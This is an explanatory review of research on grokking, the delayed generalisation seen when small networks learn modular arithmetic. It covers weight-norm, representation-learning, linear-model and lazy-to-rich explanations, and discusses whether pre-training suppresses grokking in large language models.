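# Whether grokking occurs in large language models, and why pre-training may suppress it

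## What is grokking, and what would count as grokking in a language model?

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples but keeps failing on examples it has not seen, and it starts to get those right only after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*, where they reported it in very small networks learning arithmetic tables. Researchers still disagree about whether it also happens in large language models. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the dramatic delays in arithmetic to representation learning, in which the network builds a useful internal encoding of the numbers. A model that already has good encodings would therefore be less likely to show a delay.

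### Training, memorisation and generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network example inputs, measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers (the loss), and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each such change is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Researchers normally hold back some examples, called test or validation examples, without using them to adjust the weights. The network's accuracy on these held-out examples indicates whether it has learned anything that carries over to new cases.

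A network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them one by one or by generalising, which means finding a rule that extends to new examples. Training accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two, so researchers also measure accuracy on held-out examples, which the network was not trained on. In most training runs, training and held-out accuracy rise more or less together. When training accuracy keeps improving and held-out accuracy does not, practitioners call it overfitting, and many would stop the run. Grokking attracted attention because in some of these cases, training for longer would have led the network to generalise.

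Many training recipes include weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, write it as multiplying each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the size of a training step) and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, common values in grokking experiments, a weight that training does not otherwise change loses nearly two-thirds of its size in 1,000 steps. The rule therefore favours solutions that fit the training examples with small weights.

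Language models usually train in stages. The first and by far the longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions with good answers.

### The founding experiment

Power and colleagues trained networks on part of a table showing the results of an operation on two symbols, then tested them on the missing entries, much like filling in a Sudoku puzzle. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round when they reach the modulus, as hours do on a clock, and x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Division by zero is impossible, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number appeared as an abstract symbol, with no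 indication that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

The network was a transformer, the same general design as in large language models, but with only two layers and about 400,000 weights (not counting the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the symbols). It reached almost perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-out half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. Power and colleagues deliberately made this run extreme, switching off weight decay and allowing ten times their usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin.

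The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. For another task, composing rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the median time to 99% held-out accuracy. When the training set covered around 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table increased that time by 40–50%. If the effect compounds, five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples changed little, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the curves for training and held-out accuracy were closer together. On some operations, the networks did not generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the training examples but had not generalised by the end of training, even when the training set covered 95% of the table.

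### Inside a network that groks

Much of the later work uses modular addition, often with the modulus p = 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 gives 37. Any of the 113 numbers can be added to any other or to itself, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums, about 3,830, and held out the rest. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch. The network had memorised the training sums by about epoch 1,400, and its accuracy on the held-out sums climbed to nearly 100% after around epoch 10,000.

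They then analyzed the trained network to see how it added. It places each number at an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles, so sums wrap around at 113 automatically. For every candidate answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the correct sum. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 with k = 14, but −0.990 with k = 35. The network adds the results for five values of k, which puts the correct answer well ahead of the others.

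Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished algorithm used, so they could look for them in earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). One of their measures removes those frequencies from the network's output and recomputes the loss on the training sums. If the loss goes up, the network was relying on the general rule even for sums it had memorised. This measure rose steadily between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, so the rule was forming gradually well before the jump in accuracy. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that the rule had made redundant.

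This is strong evidence for one small network and one task, but similar evidence is harder to get elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They must therefore already know what rule to look for, and nobody knows the rules behind most of what a language model does.

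Weight decay is central to this account but is not part of the definition of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint on memorising, whereas the 2022 division run grokked without weight decay.

### Too little data, and too much

Nanda and colleagues also varied how many of the 12,769 sums the network trained on. Grokking appeared only in the middle of the range.

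| Share used for training | Number of sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | about 1,280 to 2,550 | Memorises; no generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30–50% | about 3,830 to 6,380 | Groks, more slowly with less data |
| 60% or more | about 7,660 and up | Generalises at once, with no delay |

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why there should be a lower limit on dataset size. Memorising requires larger weights as the dataset grows, because each additional example must be memorised too. A general rule already covers the new examples, so its weights don't need to grow. With very few examples, memorising requires smaller weights than the rule does, but above some dataset size it requires larger ones. Weight decay then favours the rule, and the network eventually switches to it. Near that dataset size the two solutions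 can coexist, and Varma and colleagues found networks that generalised late and only in part, one of them to 83% test accuracy.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, call the threshold the critical data size, meaning the smallest number of training examples with which a given model, on a given kind of data, can be expected to reach its converged test accuracy. Below it, the model memorises and never generalises. In their runs on addition with p = 113, a one-layer transformer grokked with 2,000 training sums, fitting them within 500 steps and reaching 100% test accuracy at about step 3,500. With 1,000 or 1,500 sums, its test accuracy stayed under 50%. With considerably more than 2,000, it generalised at about step 500, while it was fitting the training sums. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not generalise when trained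 on 16% of the addition table, which is the share that 2,000 sums represents, so the threshold evidently depends on the model and the training recipe as well as on the task.

The range in which grokking occurs can also be very narrow, or empty, so it is not unusual for a model to fail to grok, even in arithmetic. When Nanda and colleagues raised the modulus to 401, networks that trained on 5% or 10% of the table never generalised, and those that trained on 20% or 30% generalised immediately. Model size also matters. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division, always with half the table. The smaller ones that could learn the task often generalised with no delay, because they found the rule faster than they could have memorised the answers. For the moduli 197 and 199, at least one of the ten runs at every size they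 tried showed no delay.

### Three tests

A claim that some model has grokked should pass three tests:

1. The model fits its training examples first.
2. At that point it fails on unseen examples of the same task.
3. With training continued, it succeeds on those unseen examples much later.

Song and Ye measure the delay as the difference between the first epoch at which training accuracy reaches 99% and the first at which held-out accuracy reaches 98%. They count a delay of zero as no grokking. They set the held-out threshold slightly lower because some runs hovered just above 98% for many epochs, and they did not want to count those. There is no agreed minimum delay for grokking. The network needed roughly 1,000 times as many steps to generalise as to fit the training data in the 2022 division run, and about seven times as many in the addition experiments described above.

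The unseen examples must also be "of the same task". In the arithmetic experiments, the network trains on a random selection of entries from the table, so the unseen sums are no harder than the others. If the unseen examples are harder or of another kind, late success on them may only mean that they take longer to learn.

### A delay is different from a sudden gain

Plots of grokking usually show a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement, but grokking also requires a delay between memorising the training data and generalising. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing fresh random numbers at every step. There are ten billion possible pairs, so the network almost never saw the same one twice. Its loss fell in several abrupt drops, roughly one for each digit of the answer. But the network had memorised nothing beforehand, and its training and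 test losses coincided throughout, so this was not grokking. When they restricted the same kind of network to 700 fixed examples, it memorised them and then grokked.

They saw the same thing when a network had to spot a repeated stretch in a random sequence of tokens and continue it. The ability appeared suddenly both with fresh data and with 512 fixed examples, but with fresh data there was no gap between training and test loss, while with the fixed examples the ability appeared late. Real language models learn to do something close to this task in pre-training, so an ability that appears abruptly during their training is not by itself evidence of grokking. A slow, smooth improvement on unseen examples, however, would pass all three tests if it began long after the model had fitted its training data.

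### Why pre-training is awkward to test

In arithmetic experiments, researchers split one table into training and test sets, but pre-training has no such natural split. The text mixes web pages, code and much else, and many passages recur in the same or similar form. Researchers also mostly judge the resulting model on benchmarks, which are sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics or common sense, and answering those is a different task from predicting the next token. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, give this mismatch as one reason why the usual comparison of training and test accuracy doesn't work. Researchers can still construct a split afterwards. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) sorts test sentences by whether their key phrase occurs word for word in the training text, and measures how much later the sentences without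 such a match reach 80% accuracy. This is a sensible substitute, though a phrase with no exact match may still closely resemble many others in the training text.

The next difficulty is that pre-training involves little repetition. The addition network trained on each of its 3,830 sums about 10,000 times before it generalised, whereas pre-training typically uses each document about once. If a batch of text is new, the loss on it before the weights change is a loss on unseen examples, and there is no earlier point at which the model had fitted only that batch. The same is true of the five-digit addition with fresh numbers. Li and colleagues observe that the loss on a document can even settle before the model trains on it. They attribute this to the model combining what it has learned from other text, and concede that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.

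It is also unclear when a language model has "fitted" its training data. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it is zero only if that probability is exactly 1. Nanda and colleagues point out that this never happens, even in arithmetic, but there researchers can instead check whether the network gets all its training sums right. Ordinary text has no equivalent test, because many different words can follow "she opened the" and even a perfect predictor would be uncertain which comes next. Li and colleagues therefore count a piece of text as memorised from the checkpoint at which its loss falls below a small threshold and afterwards stays close to its final value. Text can meet that condition because the model has stored it, or because it is easy to predict for anyone who knows the language. This matters for the delayed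 gains they report, because generalisation can lag behind memorisation only in the first case.

Grokking is much easier to test for in fine-tuning. The dataset is small, and experimenters can train on it as many times as they like and hold out part of it from the start. But the pre-training data may already have included the held-out examples, or very similar ones.

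## Why would grokking depend on learning representations from scratch?

Networks that learn arithmetic grok with ordinary settings, while networks that learn to classify images normally don't. *Omnigrok*, by Liu and colleagues, tries to explain the difference. It argues that a network whose weights are too large fits its training examples quickly but generalises only after something, usually weight decay, has shrunk the weights. It also argues that ordinary starting weights are too large for arithmetic because the network has to discover a good way to represent numbers. The paper's conjecture about language models follows from this second claim.

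### Why large weights delay generalisation

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures how large a network's weights are overall. Liu and colleagues measured how well a network can do at each norm. For each of many norms, they trained the network to minimize its training loss, rescaled the weights back to that norm after every step, and recorded the final training and test losses.

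The training loss looks like an L when plotted against the norm. A network with very small weights cannot fit the training examples, so its loss is high. As the norm grows, the loss falls to nearly zero and stays there however large the weights become. The test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point near a critical norm, w_c. Above w_c, the network can fit all its training examples and still fail on new ones. Liu and colleagues call this the LU mechanism.

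Suppose a network starts with a weight norm w₀ well above w_c. Many sets of weights at that norm fit the training examples without generalising, and training soon finds one of them. The training loss is then almost zero, so it barely changes the weights any further. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards smaller weights, the network stays where it is. Weak weight decay moves it slowly towards w_c, which produces grokking, and strong weight decay moves it there faster. A network that starts below w_c generalises quickly with or without weight decay.

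### How long the delay should last

The argument gives a formula for the delay. Once the network has fitted its training examples, weight decay is nearly the only thing changing the weights, and it shrinks the norm w at a rate proportional to the norm itself:

dw/dt = −γw, so w(t) = w₀e^(−γt)

Here γ is the strength of the weight decay, which the previous section wrote as λ. The network generalises when w(t) reaches w_c. Setting w₀e^(−γt) = w_c and solving for t gives

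t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

This formula leaves out the learning rate, η. AdamW, the training algorithm in many grokking experiments, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηγ at every step, so the number of steps is close to ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ). With a learning rate of 0.001 and an initial norm twice w_c, this is about 693 steps for a weight decay of 1 and about 6,930 for a weight decay of 0.1.

| Starting norm | Steps with weight decay 1 | Steps with weight decay 0.1 |
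|---|---|---|
| 2 × w_c | 693 | 6,930 |
| 4 × w_c | 1,386 | 13,860 |
| 10 × w_c | 2,303 | 23,030 |

The delay depends far more on weight decay than on the starting norm here. Cutting weight decay to a tenth makes the delay ten times as long, while raising the starting norm from 2w_c to 10w_c makes it only about 3.3 times as long.

Liu and colleagues first tested the prediction on a toy problem. One small network, the teacher, produced the correct outputs for 100 training inputs and 100 test inputs, and a second network of the same design, the student, learned to imitate it. When they doubled the usual starting weights, the student never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalised sooner with a weight decay of 1. With halved starting weights, it always generalised quickly. When they varied the weight decay between 0.03 and 1 with the doubled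 weights, the time the student took to reach 95% accuracy on the training examples did not change, but the time to reach 95% on the test examples was inversely proportional to the weight decay, as the formula predicts.

The same relation held for a transformer learning addition modulo 113, as the weight decay and the time each varied by a factor of about 100. This supports the idea that weight decay controls how quickly grokking happens. It is weaker evidence that grokking depends on a change in the norm, because any process that weight decay drives at a rate proportional to its strength would give the same result.

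In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the norm more directly by scaling the addition network's initial weights to 0.8 times their usual size and keeping the norm fixed there throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose nearly together, so the delay almost disappeared. This suggests that changing the norm can remove grokking in a network that would otherwise grok.

### Limits of the weight-norm explanation

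According to the formula, a network without weight decay should never generalise late, yet the division network in the 2022 study did. Liu and colleagues also saw a late drop in test loss without weight decay, in a network that predicted a property of molecules from 200 training examples and started with weights three times their usual size. They infer that training itself can favour certain solutions even when no explicit rule shrinks the weights. That is plausible, but the formula does not predict how long such a delay should last.

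The norm is also a poor description of what a network computes. In *Paper+Summary*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Hobbhahn (2022) doubted that fixing the weight norm could be enough for every task, and a commenter gave a specific objection. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. In such a network, one can double all the weights in one layer and halve those in the next without changing any output. This changes the norm but has no effect on how well the network generalises.

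An *Omnigrok* co-author agreed in the same thread that the link between norm and generalisation is imperfect, and suggested a more careful claim about how common generalising solutions are at each norm. If someone scales up standard starting weights and keeps the norm there, training tends to find a solution that fits the training examples but fails on others, even though generalising solutions with that norm exist. This gap often appeared only with a small training set, and the co-author did not yet know why. The ReLU objection doesn't refute this claim, but the claim depends on how training searches for solutions, which a plot of loss against norm doesn't show.

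Large weights may also slow the search itself. Adam, the algorithm on which AdamW builds, changes every weight by roughly the same amount per step, so large weights change by a smaller proportion. Signal IA Rouge, a website that summarises AI papers, describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers held the norm at a fixed multiple of its critical value and found that the delay grew exponentially with that multiple. If the summary is right, those networks generalised without their norm ever falling to w_c, so the delay cannot simply have been the time their weights took to shrink. Some of the networks that seemed unable to generalise at high norms may just have needed longer.

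### Why arithmetic needs a good code

Standard starting weights usually have a norm no larger than w_c, so on the LU account most networks should not grok by default. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on several other kinds of data by enlarging the starting weights, but they concede that this is "a bit artificial". Enlarging the weights also doesn't explain why arithmetic networks grok with standard weights. To explain that, they argue that w_c is lower for a good representation than for a bad one.

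They show this with a simple model of addition. To add two numbers, the network adds their embeddings (the vectors that stand for them) and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that has to produce the answer.

The ten numbers from 0 to 9 form 55 pairs, counting 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as one, but only 19 different sums, from 0 to 18. If the embeddings place the numbers at equal distances along a line, 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 give the decoder the same input. The decoder then has only 19 inputs to learn, and once it gets 3 + 4 right it also gets 2 + 5 right, even if it has never seen that pair. If the embeddings are random, the two pairs give it unrelated inputs, so it has 55 separate cases to learn, and learning one does not help with the others. For 113 numbers, there are 225 cases with evenly spaced embeddings and 6,441 with random ones. In general, with p numbers, the number of cases grows in proportion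 to p if the embeddings are evenly spaced and p² if they are random.

A decoder needs larger weights to learn more separate cases. A network starts with random embeddings, which give the decoder many separate cases to learn, and standard starting weights suit that task. If the network later finds the orderly code, the decoder has fewer cases to learn and the same weights are too large. An arithmetic network can therefore reach the region where grokking occurs without anybody enlarging its weights. The weight norm of the transformer learning addition modulo 113 followed this pattern, rising at first, peaking while the network was overfitting, and falling below its starting value as the network generalised.

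Earlier in 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had developed part of this idea with three other researchers. Their "effective theory", a simplified description of how embeddings become orderly during training, attributes grokking to the slow formation of good representations. The Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), to which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark belonged, summarises the theory's four learning phases, or kinds of outcome.

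| Phase | Does the network fit its training examples? | Does it generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, quickly |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, but only after memorising |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |
| Confusion | No | No |

Embeddings become orderly only in the comprehension and grokking phases. A network's phase depends largely on regularisation, which covers techniques such as weight decay that discourage the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Too little regularisation leads the network to memorise those examples, while too much prevents it from fitting them. The grokking phase borders the memorisation phase, so on this theory a network that groks has come close to never generalising.

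### How the network gets from a random code to an orderly one

*Omnigrok* combines the two ideas by treating the decoder's norm and the quality of the code as two coordinates on a map. Liu and colleagues define the messiness of a code, m, by mixing random embeddings with evenly spaced ones:

R = m × R_random + (1 − m) × R_linear

At messiness m = 1 the embeddings are random, and at m = 0 the numbers lie in order along a line. For each combination of norm and messiness, the researchers held both fixed, trained the decoder, and measured its losses.

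Messiness strongly affected the test loss but only weakly affected the training loss, because a decoder with large enough weights can fit the training sums under almost any code. Training can therefore improve the code only through the code's small effect on the training loss, even though the code largely determines whether the network generalises.

In a typical run on this map, the network starts with a random code, and its decoder grows until it fits the training sums. The training loss is then nearly flat, so the embeddings stop changing, while weight decay keeps shrinking the decoder. Eventually the decoder is barely large enough to fit the sums with such a messy code, and the training loss starts to rise. Training can lower the loss again by enlarging the decoder or tidying the code. Weight decay works against larger weights, so the network gradually moves towards tidier codes, which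 need smaller decoders, until it reaches a code that also works for unseen sums.

Liu and colleagues calculate how long this takes:

t = (L + h tan θ)/(ηγ)

L is how far the logarithm of the norm has to fall in total, and h is how much messiness the network has to remove. The angle θ, measured from the norm axis, is the steepness of the edge of the region in which the decoder can fit the training sums. Weight decay pushes only along that axis, so the network moves more slowly along a steeper edge. If L is ln(w₀/w_c), the first term is the earlier formula for shrinking the weights. The other term, h tan θ/(ηγ), is the extra time the network needs to improve its code.

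This additional time could be most of the delay. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the delay was about 8,600 steps. Liu and colleagues reproduced that experiment with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. At those settings, 8,600 steps of weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of more than 5,000. Networks don't start with weights thousands of times too large, so something must have slowed the shrinkage. A slow search for a better code would do that, though the calculation can't show that it was the cause.

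The formula also fits earlier findings on how the amount of data affects generalisation. In the toy addition task, the angle was smaller with 55 training sums than with 45, so generalisation should come sooner with more data. With 35 or 25 sums, the edge of the region never reached the generalising solution, so the network should memorise the sums and never generalise, however long it trains. This is one explanation for the critical data size.

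Liu and colleagues call the path across the map a thought experiment. It assumes that the decoder adapts to each new code much faster than the code changes, and that the embeddings move in a straight line from their random starting positions to an orderly row. They acknowledge that real training may not satisfy either assumption, but offer the rise and fall of the norm in the real addition network as support for the general picture.

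If a network already has a good code, it has no messiness to remove, so h is zero and the formula's additional term disappears. Any remaining delay is the time needed to shrink weights that are too large.

### The comparison with handwritten digits

*Omnigrok* uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, as its main contrast case. The network is trained to identify the digit in each image. With all 60,000 training images and standard starting weights, training and test error are both low and grokking does not occur.

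Liu and colleagues repeated the messiness experiment with these images. They mixed the ordinary pixels with an artificial perfect code, in which every picture of a 2 became a grid filled with the number 2, and likewise for the other digits. They varied the mixture from all pixels to all code and measured the losses at different norms. Training and test loss behaved alike, and both changed very little with the mixture. The researchers conclude that raw pixels are already close to an ideal code for this task. They estimate that a better representation might raise test accuracy on MNIST from 95% to 100%, whereas in arithmetic it raises accuracy from random guessing to 100%.

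They could nevertheless make an MNIST network grok by training it on 1,000 images instead of 60,000 and enlarging its starting weights (ninefold in one set of runs). The network then fitted its training images quickly but improved on the test images much later. A similar treatment produced a weaker delay on film reviews. When they gave an MNIST network more training images, it generalised over a wider range of weight norms, and the delay shrank or vanished.

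The effect also depended on the loss. Those runs used the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output. With cross-entropy, the standard loss based on the probability of the correct answer, the effect was milder, and Liu and colleagues had to cut the training set to 200 images and multiply the starting weights by 100 to see it. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early on, stayed there for a long time, and eventually reached 75%, while training accuracy remained at 100%. They count this as grokking. The delayed gain is real, but before it the network already scored well above the 10% expected from guessing, whereas arithmetic networks fail completely before they grok.

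The comparison only partly supports the claim about representations, because the two tasks differ greatly in the amount of data as well as in how much they depend on a good representation, and the comparison cannot separate these influences. The messiness experiment on MNIST used all 60,000 images, and with that much data even an enlarged network may not grok. The addition experiment used a few dozen sums. The runs with 1,000 images also show that a good starting representation does not rule out grokking. Pixels represent each image just as well when there are fewer images, yet with little data and large weights the network still generalised late.

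### The conjecture about language models

In the first version of *Omnigrok*, from October 2022, Liu and colleagues conjectured from the comparison with MNIST that grokking is easier to observe on tasks where the network has to learn good representations from scratch. They used this conjecture to suggest two possible reasons why large language models had shown no clear sign of grokking: language has a messy structure, and pre-training spares a model from learning its representations anew.

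By 2022, researchers had reported no clear sign of grokking in large language models. Liu and colleagues did not look for it themselves, so the conjecture extends a result about small networks to much larger ones.

In the addition example, once the model represents the numbers in order along a line, every unseen sum becomes easy at about the same time, and accuracy jumps. If language is too messy for any single representation to help this broadly, a model may instead learn many smaller regularities, each of which helps with only some sentences. Learning these one by one could make accuracy appear to improve steadily, even if the model learned several of them late.

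The argument from pre-training applies most directly to fine-tuning. A pre-trained model already has useful embeddings for words and numbers, so its representations should need little cleaning up when it starts on a new dataset. At the start of pre-training, however, its embeddings were random, like those of an untrained arithmetic network, and it had to learn representations from scratch. Good inherited representations can therefore explain why grokking would be rare in fine-tuning, but any absence of grokking from pre-training would need another explanation, such as the messy structure of language or the small amount of repetition in the training text.

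Even for fine-tuning, the conjecture is only that grokking should be harder to observe. The MNIST networks started with good representations but still grokked when their weights were too large for a small training set. Something similar could in principle happen when a language model is fine-tuned, so one or two such cases would not refute the conjecture. A better test is whether good starting representations shorten the delay when everything else stays the same.

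The passage about language models doesn't appear in the version that Liu and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2023, including its appendices. They kept the section title "Representation is key to grokking" and still concluded that the severity of grokking depends on how much a task relies on learning representations. They didn't explain the omission, so it isn't clear whether they had changed their minds about language models or thought the remark too speculative for the paper. In the forum discussion of October 2022, the co-author who replied to the ReLU objection did mention large language models, but in connection with the weight norm rather than representations. The co-author said it would be surprising if fixing the norm mattered much for training these models, but hadn't thought about it much yet.

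Another commenter in the same discussion found the role of the starting weights convincing but was not sure they understood or believed that representation learning is key to grokking. They gave no specific objection. The published paper supports the claim with the two maps, where test loss depends strongly on the code when the task is addition and hardly at all when it is MNIST, and with the argument that a better code leaves the decoder fewer cases to learn. This evidence is reasonable but less direct than the evidence about weight norm. Liu and colleagues changed the norm of a network that normally groks, and the delay almost vanished. They did not run the equivalent test for representations, which would be to give such a network good embeddings at the start and then train all of it as usual.

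## Does starting with good representations remove the delay?

Other researchers have since run the test missing from *Omnigrok* by giving networks good embeddings at the start. Their experiments bear on two claims behind the conjecture about language models. The first is that grokking happens because a network has to learn a representation. If that were always true, a model that learns no representation could never grok. The second is that a network that starts with a good representation generalises without a delay.

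Very simple models grok too, at least if accuracy alone decides what counts as grokking, which contradicts the claim about the cause of the delay. Starting with a good representation does remove the delay in small networks when the representation suits the task. But in one test, a network given number embeddings from a pre-trained model still grokked.

### Delays in models that learn no representation

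A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. It has no hidden layer in which to build a new representation of its input. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, still found long delays in such models. They gave a teacher model random weights and trained a student model to reproduce its outputs on N examples of d random numbers each. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error fell below a small threshold, as in the teacher-student experiment in *Omnigrok*.

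Let D be the list of differences between the student's weights and the teacher's. The two losses are then

training loss = DᵀΣD

loss on new examples = DᵀD

where the matrix Σ records how much the training inputs vary in each direction. New inputs vary equally in all directions on average, so an error in any direction matters equally for them. A limited training set, by chance, varies more in some directions than in others. Training quickly corrects the student's errors in the directions where the training inputs vary a lot. In the other directions it corrects them slowly, because those errors barely affect the answers to the training examples. The training loss can therefore be close to zero while the student still makes sizeable errors on new examples.

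Levi and colleagues derive a formula for the delay between 95% accuracy on the training examples and 95% on new ones. With r = d/N and a learning rate of η, it is approximately

delay = ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

The approximation assumes a very small error threshold. For examples of 1,000 numbers each and a learning rate of 0.01, it gives these delays:

| Training examples | r | Delay in steps |
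|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 40 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | about 720 |
| 1,111 | 0.9 | about 56,000 |

If there are fewer training examples than numbers in each input, the training inputs don't vary in some directions, and training never corrects the student's errors there. The student fits its examples but never fully generalises, much like an arithmetic network below the critical data size. So a linear model can reproduce both the delay and its dependence on the amount of data.

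The linear model doesn't change suddenly when its accuracy rises. Its loss on held-out examples falls steadily throughout training, and accuracy goes up when the errors drop below a threshold that the researchers chose. Levi and colleagues therefore call this kind of grokking an artefact of how they define accuracy. That description doesn't fit the division network of Power and colleagues, whose loss on held-out examples rose for most of the delay before it began to fall. Late gains in accuracy can occur without representation learning, as they do in linear models, but it remains unclear whether arithmetic networks could grok without it.

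*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in other simple models, including linear models and Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts the output for a new input from the outputs of similar known inputs. Adding irrelevant numbers to each input could lengthen the delay. The formula above may explain this, because the extra numbers raise r when the number of examples stays the same.

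A more recent result is weaker evidence. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, studied a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary between two classes of points. Once the boundary separates the training points, only those nearest to it still affect its position much. If one class has more of these nearby points, they push the boundary off centre, and it returns extremely slowly. There was no delay when the two classes had equal numbers of nearby points.

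The training points lay in a square with sides of 10 units. On new points from the same square, the classifier reached almost perfect accuracy within about 100 epochs. On points within 0.01 units of the true boundary, its accuracy recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. The long delay appeared only on test points much harder than typical training points, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the unseen examples belong to the same task. Vedantam and colleagues write that they do not observe grokking in its usual form.

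### Lazy and rich training

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a neural network might grok because it behaves like a linear model early in training and stops doing so later. The network first fits its examples with its initial features almost unchanged (lazy training), then learns new features (rich training).

If w₀ stands for the network's starting weights and w for its current ones, its output for an input x during lazy training is approximately

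f(w, x) = f(w₀, x) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

Here g(x) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight moves away from its starting value. In lazy training these rates do not change, so the network is effectively a linear model that takes g(x) as its input and can learn how to combine these features but not replace them.

A network with random starting weights has features that owe nothing to the task. On this account, a network that groks first fits its training examples with those features, which lets it answer the training examples but few others. It generalises later, when it learns features that suit the task. The delay is the time it takes to move away from its initial features. Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen:

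1. The initial features suit the task badly.
2. There is enough training data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so much that the training and test losses fall together.
3. Training starts out lazy.

They demonstrated the condition on data by training a two-layer network to learn a quadratic function of its inputs. With D inputs, the number of examples needed to learn such a function is proportional to D² for a lazy network and roughly proportional to D for a network that learns features. Between these two amounts, the network can fit its examples lazily but can generalise only by learning features. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised without a delay.

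Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights alter the output enough to fit the examples, so the features hardly change. Lowering α means the weights have to move further, which changes the features too. On the quadratic function, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering α removed it. Lowering α also removed the delay from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had trained on modular addition, and from *Omnigrok*'s MNIST network, even with that network's enlarged starting weights unchanged.

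These results offer another explanation of why large starting weights lead to grokking. Large weights make a network lazy, as a large α does. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the 529 pairs and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. This is a counterexample to the idea that grokking always consists of weights shrinking towards a critical norm. The norm may still matter in other cases. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the norm and grokking often go together, but describes the causal relationship as unclear.

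Later theoretical work has strengthened the lazy-to-rich account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. In this analysis, weight decay can start or speed up the change from lazy to rich training. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear models first, attributes grokking to a badly chosen starting point. It lists several ways to avoid the delay by starting in the rich regime, including smaller starting weights and larger target values.

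None of those remedies gives the network any knowledge of the task, so a model may generalise without a delay simply because its weights and outputs have a suitable scale. The absence of grokking in a large language model therefore wouldn't show that good representations were the reason.

### Representations improve before accuracy does

Kumar and colleagues describe the change from lazy to rich training as a sufficient but not necessary cause of grokking. The modular addition transformer did not fit this account neatly. When they trained it with AdamW and weight decay, its loss soon departed from what a linear model would give, yet it still grokked. It seems to have left the lazy regime well before it generalised.

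Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examined this early period more closely in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They divided each network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal vector, and a readout, the final layer, which turns that vector into an answer. They tracked the two separately while networks learned modular addition, how to combine rearrangements of five objects, and sparse parity. In sparse parity, the network receives 40 values of +1 or −1 and has to find the product of three of them without being told which three matter.

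To measure the encoder, Chou and colleagues grouped the internal vectors by correct answer. They randomly projected the vectors into fewer and fewer dimensions and found the smallest number of dimensions in which flat boundaries could still separate the groups at least half the time. They call this number the critical dimension, and a lower value means the encoder separates the answers more robustly.

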